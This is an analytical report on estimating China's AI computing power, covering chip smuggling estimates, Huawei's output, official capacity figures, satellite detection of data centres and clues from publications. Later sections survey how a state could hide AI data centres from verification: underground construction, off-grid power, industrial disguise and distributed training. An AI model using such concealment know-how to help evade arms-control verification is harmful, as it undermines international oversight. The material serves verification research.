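Estimates of chip smuggling have to start from the cases that came to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimated the total in two ways, one based on chips diverted from the legal supply chain outside China and the other on chips resold to buyers inside China. A smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that together cover about 157,000 allegedly diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch converts to about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about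 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch counts the other 50,000 as 111,000 H100e.

Prosecutors have not yet proved most of these allegations in court. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the hardware did. Epoch therefore assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and allowed that none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have.

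The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Dividing the 282,000 H100-equivalents allegedly smuggled by the share of smuggling that is detected gives the implied total, before any discount for false allegations or chips that never arrived.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million |
| 10% | 2.8 million |

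Epoch's main text puts the detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch relied partly on research into tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). It also argued that detection should be better than for some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments.

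Epoch combined these guesses in a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the median, and the middle 90% of results form the 90% interval. After the discounts, the diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

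Epoch estimated the number of resold chips by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times nearly 100 a month later. Selling the chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the total because it thought that roughly 18% of smuggled chips went straight to their users. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

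Epoch then averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the diversion results. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, about a third of all the compute inside China. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end smugglers would have supplied most of the compute inside China.

The interval is probably too narrow. Its low end is higher than either method's because averaging two random results tends to cancel out the extremes, which makes sense if the methods err independently. But both rely on what journalists managed to find, and if smugglers are better at hiding than Epoch assumed, both estimates are too low.

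### Three estimates with shared inputs

CNAS and ChinaTalk produced similar figures, which looks like confirmation.

| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates share some of their evidence. ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is the CNAS estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips. Zakaria counted each chip as one H100 equivalent, reasoning that smugglers would bring only the best chips. Epoch's figure for the CNAS estimate is lower in H100 equivalents because about a third of the chips were older A100s. Epoch's resale model also takes its main inputs for 2024 from CNAS, including the number of dealers and the sales of each. Epoch's diversion database is the most independent part of the three estimates, but it overlaps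 with ChinaTalk's evidence because both use the Supermicro case. News of that case alone raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates for 2025 differ mostly because they assumed different mixes of smuggled chips. Epoch assumed about half were B200s or the similar B300s, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s. The estimates differ by about 30% in the number of chips and by more than 50% in H100e.

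Customs records are a better test because they don't depend on anyone catching a smuggler. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the missing $3.2 billion was all AI servers, it would amount to very roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch's cases. This estimate covers only one route, so it is consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands, but it can't show whether that total is closer to 450,000 or 660,000.

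Searches of documents have turned up far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it also identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS said these figures almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the documents. The records are more useful for identifying the buyers. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

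### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's count, and estimates of its output have differed by a factor of four. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans put its output at 300,000 to 400,000. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) counted 805,000 and called 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Epoch later estimated about 800,000. The difference between the lowest and highest figures is around 400,000 H100e, nearly as much as all of China's legal imports.

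Part of the explanation may be that people were counting different things. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, which bought them through a shell company in breach of export controls. Each Ascend 910C chip needs two, so the stockpile could have supplied up to about 1.4 million chips. These dies would be included in an estimate of what Huawei could ship, but not in an estimate of what Chinese factories could make.

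It is also hard to tell how many dies China made itself. McGuire thinks SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, may have made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C, because Huawei's plans showed that its next chip would be less powerful. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC was producing the dies in large numbers and would soon have more than enough capacity.

Estimates of chip output depend heavily on yield, the share of dies that work. Defects are scattered across the silicon, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In Epoch's example, if 70% of small phone chips work, only about 12% of dies nearly six times larger would work at the same defect density. A modest error in estimating SMIC's defect density therefore produces a large error in estimating Huawei's output.

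Memory was the tighter limit. China bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung sent 7 million of them in the month between the controls' announcement and the deadline. At eight stacks per chip, the 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei had enough dies for 1,175,000 chips in 2025 but not enough memory to finish them all.

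They also predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026. They said it could not make even one million without more foreign memory, and that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch now expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. Patel and colleagues were nearly right about domestic HBM, which Epoch thinks will be enough for 240,000 chips. But Huawei had also designed a chip that uses slower, more plentiful memory, which they had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. That chip accounts for half of Epoch's total, and most of the rest will use leftover or smuggled HBM.

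Epoch calls its estimate of the amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) smuggled into China highly speculative. It looked at two Samsung distributors that allegedly sell restricted HBM to China, counted any unusual increase in their monthly revenue as smuggling, and divided that increase by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

Like its count of DeepSeek's chips, SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's output changed when others cited it. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis as expecting only 200,000 to 300,000 finished Huawei chips in 2025. The report by Patel and colleagues gives 805,000 for 2025, and a figure of the size McGuire cites is its forecast for 2026 with Chinese memory alone. The mistake did not change McGuire's main conclusion, because the analysis also tested 800,000 chips a year and still found Huawei producing only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power. It matters more for judging whether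 China could manage without Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of compute in China, at least on paper.

### Chips rented abroad

The largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's sum is the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. American rules generally let them rent chips in other countries even when they could not legally import those chips. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025).

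Zakaria estimated a range for each known site or group of sites, then scaled the estimates up to account for undiscovered sites. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. A rule proposed in January 2024 would have required such providers to identify their customers, but it never took effect.

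The delay in sending data between countries seems unlikely to seriously hinder Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs, though Zakaria cites it as a reason to doubt that they could. During training, chips exchange data mainly with others in the same building, and the engineers in Malaysia had used suitcases to carry the data that had to move between countries.

Whether to count rented chips depends on what the estimate is for. They add to what Chinese companies can build today, but the host country could cut off access, and a secret state programme would have good reason to avoid renting from foreign owners. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's count falls to about 1.8 million H100e.

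### Checking the total against demand

A day after publishing Zakaria's count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, based on the work China's chips have to do. Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. If the chips installed for this work are busy 55% of the time, as Corvino assumed, China would need about 431,000. Corvino added 128,000 for training, based on DeepSeek's published figure for V3 and guesses about how many models other laboratories train. The total of about 558,000 is the minimum needed for all this work.

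Many chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve, so Corvino assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment. Dividing 558,000 working chips by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total. Corvino and Zakaria did not share their numbers until both had finished.

The match is weak evidence because the 20% came largely from conversations and other people's estimates. At 10% the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Corvino also seems to have allowed for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for users or for the next training run. By Corvino's own figures, only about 271,000 chips are working at any moment, and dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million.

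### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes its own totals for what it calls intelligent computing capacity, measured in exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second). The total reached 1,590 exaflops in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026), and 2,185 by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

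An exaflop figure means little unless the analyst knows the size of the numbers the chips are working on. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, said that the total for March 2026 referred to 16-bit operations. If the 2025 total does too, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, fairly close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China. An analyst who mistakenly divided by the H100's 8-bit speed would get 800,000.

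Comparisons with supercomputers are misleading for the same reason. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the March figure of 1,882 exaflops with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that uses a more demanding test. By the article's estimate, the total would be between 120 and 230 exaflops on the Top500's standard. China has also stopped submitting its best machines to the ranking, so the true gap between the two measures is much smaller than the headline suggests.

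The official figures don't agree with each other either. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the head of China's National Institute of Data Development gave a total equal to 2,400 exaflops for June 2026, about 10% more than the industry ministry's figure for the same date. An article from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) put intelligent capacity at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024. Growth from 90 to 1,590 exaflops in a year would be almost eighteenfold, which no estimate of China's chip supply could explain. Either officials changed what they counted or one of the figures is wrong.

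The industry ministry also reported that computing facilities were 71.4% utilised in June 2026, compared with the 20% Corvino assumed. The two figures presumably measure different things, because putting 71.4% into Corvino's formula would give China fewer than 800,000 H100e in total, less than ChinaTalk's estimate of domestic production alone.

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) avoided these problems by using only Chinese systems that Epoch had verified, and treated the result as a lower bound. This is a safer way to show what China certainly has, but a low count may only mean that China hides its data centres well.

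### What the total says about capability

None of these disputes changes the broad comparison with the United States. Even the top of ChinaTalk's range, 4.8 million H100e, is less than a quarter of the world's compute. Epoch estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

Computing power matters most for how widely a country can use AI. If two countries had equally good models but one had five times the computing power, that country could run roughly five times as many copies of its model to write software or search for weaknesses in a rival's networks. Its researchers could also try more ideas. A gap this large would be a serious handicap for China even if its best model matched the best American one.

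A rival's total computing power is a poor guide to how good its models will be. Corvino estimates that China's training pool is less than 5% of its compute, yet by simple division that pool could supply all the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 in under a day. Whether a developer can carry out a larger training run depends on how many good chips it can connect. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The total also doesn't account for improvements in method.

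CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that compute should be the main measure of technological competition between the two countries, but warns against measuring what is easy to quantify instead of what matters. The number of chips in a country is easier to estimate than how their owners use them. An analyst who learned that China had 4 million H100e instead of 2 million should expect Chinese companies to serve more users and run more experiments, but still wouldn't know whether anyone had committed 200,000 of those chips to a single training run.

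## Finding data centres, including hidden ones

A count of a country's chips does not show where they are or how many are at each site. Big data centres are easy to see from above, so researchers can use commercial satellite images to estimate how much computing power one holds. This method works best on large sites whose owners are not trying to hide them.

### From a photograph to a compute figure

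Researchers usually find a site by following a lead, and rarely by scanning a whole country. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts usually start with news stories, company announcements or existing databases. After The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, warned that even very large data centres may not be feasible to find without a tip, because the buildings can look too generic.

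Three kinds of equipment help tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The chips produce so much heat that some of the cooling machinery is usually outside, in rows of boxes or towers with fans on top. Backup diesel generators stand in lines beside the halls. A substation brings in power from the grid, although in China it is often inside a plain building with only the cables showing. A big flat-roofed building with trucks around its edges and none of this equipment is probably a warehouse.

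The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of power. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling has to match it. Epoch's researchers compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and size of the fans predict how much heat a unit can remove. From this they calculate IT power, the supply available to the servers and networking equipment:

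IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model estimates that the towers provide 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW.

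The method has worked less well at other sites. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and first calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of its size. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside. Epoch thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. That may be optimistic for Chinese sites, since most of the data centres Epoch has studied are American.

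The analysts then turn power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

Epoch often assumes that a data centre draws 1.74 times as much power as its chips, so 100 MW would support about 57,000 chips that draw 1 kilowatt (kW) each. Roof images do not show which chips are inside, so if the owner has not disclosed the type, Epoch infers it from estimates of the owner's recent purchases. It then converts the chip count into H100e and can compare the total with the owner's likely supply.

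### Huawei's Horinger site

In October 2023, workers began clearing land for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI followed the construction building by building but left out one of the site's three zones because it lacks the cooling that AI chips need.

| Date of evidence | Newly operating building | Total IT power | Total compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
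| May 2026 | Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Spinning fans are the best sign that a building is operating. Satellite cameras can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning blade leaves coloured smears in the image. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. They added Building 4 to the total only in May, when its fans were spinning and cars were parked outside.

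Epoch converted 170 MW to 81,000 H100e by assuming that the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C and that about 76% of the racks were occupied, the reported rate for the wider Horinger development area. A rough calculation shows that these figures are consistent. If every chip were a 910C, 81,000 H100e would be about 105,000 chips. Each would have about 1.2 kW if they shared 76% of the power, or 0.7 kW for the chip alone after Epoch's usual overhead, which is about what an H100 draws.

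The result is still uncertain. The site would hold about 107,000 H100e if its racks were full, and if the power figure is off by a factor of 1.4, that alone could put the total anywhere from 58,000 to 113,000. Chip supply does not narrow this range, because Horinger would need only about 12% of the computing power in the 910Bs and 910Cs that ChinaTalk counted.

The construction schedule may be more useful for warning than the site's current capacity. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. Building 6 was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch expects it to open in February 2028 and bring the site to 141,000 H100e. Anyone watching the site therefore has about eighteen months' notice of the extra capacity, though not of how Huawei will use it.

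### What runs inside

A data centre's power is a poor guide to its compute unless the analyst knows which chips it uses. Epoch's entries for three other sites, *Alibaba Zhangbei*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Google Omaha*, show how much the ratio of compute to power varies.

| Site | Chips, as estimated by Epoch | IT power | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangbei, China | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |
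| Horinger, China | Huawei 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Ulanqab, China | Huawei 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Omaha, United States | Google's own chips | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |

Zhangbei and Horinger have almost identical power supplies, but Horinger has two and a half times the compute. If Alibaba had filled Zhangbei with 910Cs, the roof would look the same, but at Ulanqab's ratio of compute to power the site would have about 94,000 H100e, three times Epoch's estimate.

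Analysts may not know whose chips a site holds either. VNET, a data-centre operator, runs the Ulanqab campus, and Epoch lists the chips there only as "possibly" ByteDance's. VNET has said that the site handles work related to training, but satellite images can't confirm this. Even at Omaha, Epoch suggests that Google DeepMind uses the chips but marks this as speculative.

Thermal cameras can show that machines are running, but not what they are doing. In December 2025, SatVu, which sells thermal images from space, published a picture that it said showed activity inside a data centre in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). A bitcoin-mining company owned the data centre, but AI chips would also have been hot. Intercepting a site's internet traffic might not help much, because chips in a training run exchange data over the building's internal network (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a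 GPU*). An insider could far more easily reveal what the machines are doing.

The inside of a data centre is visible from above only briefly, before the roof goes on. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images taken then may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

### Checking what companies say

Imagery is more reliable for testing claims about construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image taken eighteen days earlier, which showed unfinished foundations. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 but later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

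A report of a much larger Chinese data centre is harder to judge. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had finished a 1 GW data centre containing only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center*. Bloomberg's source was one unnamed person, and TNW's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* noted that Z.ai had not confirmed the chip details. Investors evidently believed the story, as Z.ai's shares rose 37% (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*).

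If analysts know where the site is, they should be able to check its size easily, because a gigawatt is about six times Horinger's IT power and would need a vast amount of cooling equipment. They can also use chip supply as a partial test, without any imagery. At Horinger's ratio of chips to IT power, a gigawatt of IT power would support about 480,000 H100e, more than half of what Epoch expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. One start-up seems unlikely to have received that many by July.

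The same source said that Z.ai had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. A cluster of 10,000 910Cs would need only about 16 MW. Z.ai may well have finished the buildings and the power supply, as the report said, but the chips running in July probably drew a small fraction of a gigawatt.

### Sites too small to stand out

Koopmanschap and Barten wrote *How to Catch a GPU* to find out where enforcement of an international AI agreement would break down. They concluded that the search for hidden computing power would fail first, because small data centres look and behave like ordinary buildings.

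| Compute | Power | Cooling visible outside | What it could pass for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Very little of the same size |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any mid-size business |

A site with 10,000 H100e could fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on such a small building would look odd. A facility with 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre container.

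Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. A utility would notice a constant 10 MW load, but a 100 kW load would be hard to pick out among millions of commercial customers. Even a large steady load could belong to a smelter, paper mill or bitcoin miner, and a rival government is unlikely to let its utilities share their records.

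The main evidence that satellites can find data centres above 10 MW comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to distinguish images of data centres from images of other buildings. It found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total sample size, so the perfect score above 10 MW could be based on a hundred sites or on five. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. They also do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a national search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. They acknowledge that their threshold depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able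 to find smaller sites.

Important work could fit below even a reliable 10 MW detection threshold. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would need about 2 MW by Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb. The amount of compute that fits under the threshold is also growing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so after three years a building with the same power supply could hold about four times as much compute.

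Less efficient chips make a data centre harder to hide because they use more power. At Horinger's ratio, 10,000 H100 equivalents would need about 21 MW, twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume for Nvidia hardware. This would give a secret Chinese project a reason to prefer smuggled Nvidia chips, besides their better software.

### Deliberate concealment

The thresholds above apply to owners who are not trying to hide their data centres. If owners do try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they expect sites near the top of that range to be difficult to hide. Most public research, including theirs, is about treaties, which might give inspectors access to suspect sites. An intelligence agency watching an unwilling rival has no right to such access, but it can use spies and intercepts, which treaty researchers omit or cover only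 briefly.

Building a data centre underground hides the halls and racks, but it still produces excavated rock, construction traffic and heat that has to be released. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes how a private group used commercial imagery to spot new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. But that group already knew where to look, and Scher and Thiergart caution that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. Ground sensors might pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, but they have to be close to the site, so they can only help confirm an existing suspicion.

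An owner can also avoid the electricity grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred MW. A state with that technology could power a large site without appearing in a utility's records. Gas turbines are easier for most owners to obtain, but they are easy to see. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 turbines in 2025, when xAI had been seeking permission for only 15.

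A military base would offer a hidden data centre some cover, since it has fences, guards and its own generators, and local people would not expect an explanation for a new building. But foreign agencies already watch bases closely, so an unremarkable industrial estate might be safer. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judged that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building was easier than putting it underground or under the sea, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention.

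Teague and colleagues mainly studied the seabed, where heat would disperse before most satellites could detect it. They found that a training run on 100,000 H100e was possible there, but only for a state willing to accept high costs and long delays. Large clusters need frequent repairs. Meta's developers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s. Teague and colleagues also concluded that monitors would have a much better chance of noticing the construction than the finished site, since only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the power cables such a site would need.

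A developer could instead spread training over many small sites, each too small for satellites to pick out. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, judges in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. That judgement assumes an agreement under which the United States and China could inspect each other's sites, and inspecting one site could expose the rest. No such agreement exists. Without inspections, the main risk to the developer is that every extra site needs its own staff, deliveries and network links, any of which might reveal the operation.

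Suppliers may know about a site that cameras miss, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists suppliers' documents, infrared images and social media posts as possible clues, but acknowledges that a well-hidden site with good security would be hard to find with these methods.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

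Chip records can be used to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster without detecting it. Koopmanschap and Barten start with Epoch's total of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

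For a single site, the bound is probably far too high. A million H100s would draw about 1 GW by the paper's own rule of thumb, and would nearly match the world's largest AI data centre. To reach it, somebody would have to gather almost every untraced chip in the world in one place without anyone noticing.

The bound has a more serious weakness in the other direction, because it counts a chip as traced when its owner is known, even if its location is not. For instance, Beijing could tell Huawei, a known owner, to send 100,000 chips to a secret site, and they would still count as traced. A state with enough control over its companies could build a hidden cluster entirely from chips that outsiders had already counted.

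Most chips whose location is unknown are probably not hidden. By December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 in Epoch's data and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Horinger, Zhangbei and Ulanqab together hold about 236,000 H100e, or 13% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimated was in China a year earlier. The rest could include a secret cluster, but much of it is probably in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody outside China has yet identified and measured.

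## Reading papers, patents and silences

A hidden data centre still needs researchers, and most AI researchers have published under their own names. Their papers and patents show what they could do before any secret project began, and if they suddenly stop publishing, that might be a sign that one has started. Anyone can read this material, but it reveals little about the methods that companies now keep to themselves.

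### What a paper gives away

Most AI papers describe experiments. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that empirical work made up 94% of papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024, while theory made up 6%, down from 10% a decade earlier. Readers need to know what the researchers trained and on what data before they can believe the result, and many papers also name the chips. An analyst can often use these details to estimate how much compute a group had, as outsiders did with DeepSeek's V3.

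The same study used a language model to sort the papers. The model classed 10.3% of those accepted by one 2019 conference as theoretical, fairly close to the 9% of submissions that their authors had labelled that way. An intelligence agency could use a similar method to sort far more Chinese papers than its staff could read.

Small technical details can reveal which hardware a developer is planning for. In August 2025 DeepSeek announced that its V3.1 model would support UE8M0 FP8, an 8-bit number format that suits Chinese-made chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a tracker from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. The announcement was useful evidence about demand for those chips, but it did not show that DeepSeek had trained V3.1 on them, since a developer may only want its customers to be able to run the model on Chinese hardware.

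Papers also list their authors' employers and often their funders. The commercial intelligence company Strider (2025) used affiliations to count more than 8,000 publications since 2020 on which researchers at British organisations had worked with institutes linked to the Chinese military. Nearly 400 involved the National University of Defense Technology, which the United States has sanctioned. Strider's companion study of American organisations, *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025), found that such collaboration had declined only modestly since 2019.

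These counts show who works with whom, but they provide very little evidence of how good anyone's AI is. They cover all of science and engineering, and the American count includes papers written with the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that have military ties but also do plenty of civilian research.

Citation maps try to show which subjects are growing. If many later papers cite the same two earlier ones, those two probably address related problems, so software can group papers by subject without understanding them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2021) publishes similar maps, using high-impact papers for science and high-value patents for technology. But citations take time to build up. Specialists recognised the importance of DeepSeek's V2 paper by reading it, without waiting for citations.

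A change in who gets published can be a quicker clue. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that taking part in elite AI conferences now correlates strongly with access to specialised hardware. If an obscure institute suddenly has several papers accepted there, it may well have more chips than analysts have counted.

### Patents arrive late

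Most patent offices publish an application 18 months after it is first filed. If DeepSeek had filed one on the day it released R1, in January 2025, outsiders would normally have seen it in July 2026, a month after the Five Eyes warning. In China, applicants can ask for earlier publication, but the government keeps defence patents secret.

Patents also suit some inventions better than others. A company is often better off keeping a training method secret, because a patent would disclose it to competitors, and the company would struggle to prove that one of them was using it inside a private data centre.

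Patent totals can therefore misrepresent a country's strength in AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences counted 12,284 Chinese "triadic" patents between 2014 and 2019, only 4.5% of the world total. A triadic patent is one that the inventor has sought in the United States, Europe and Japan, which is expensive and usually worthwhile only for a valuable invention. The count covers every technology, not just AI, and a company with no plans to sell abroad has little reason to file in all three places.

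Recorded Future recommends watching patents as an indicator of AI's spread into ordinary use. That seems a better use for them. A manufacturer that patents an AI system for inspecting car parts probably hopes to sell it, and an 18-month delay matters less for forecasting how industry will change over a decade.

### Flerov's letter

The classic inference from missing papers concerns the atomic bomb. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without anything hitting them. Two years later, as a junior officer on an aviation course, Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to *The New York Review of Books*' 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the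 Bomb*.

Flerov's inference was strong because little else could explain the silence. Scientists in several countries had been racing to publish on nuclear fission. No company was yet selling anything based on it. Well-known chemists, metallurgists and mathematicians had also disappeared from the journals, which a loss of interest among physicists could not explain.

The silence began well before the large project that Flerov inferred. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* ("Participation in the Soviet Atomic Project"), date the disappearance of open papers on uranium to mid-1940. Physicists had started the silence themselves, and Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how one group tried in spring 1939 to restrict knowledge of chain reactions. The US Army took over the work only in 1942. Anyone who inferred a vast weapons programme from the first missing papers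 would have been wrong at the time, but would have had about five years' warning of the first bomb.

The letter probably changed little. Soviet intelligence already had the text of a British report on the military use of atomic energy by October 1941. Dyakov and Gurevich say that the fate of Flerov's original letters to the government is still unclear, although one did reach Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science in the wartime government. Kaftanov had visited the Berlin laboratory where fission was discovered, and understood the subject. Serious work began only in the spring of 1943. Flerov could tell from the journals that the Americans were hiding something about fission, but the British report said that a bomb was feasible.

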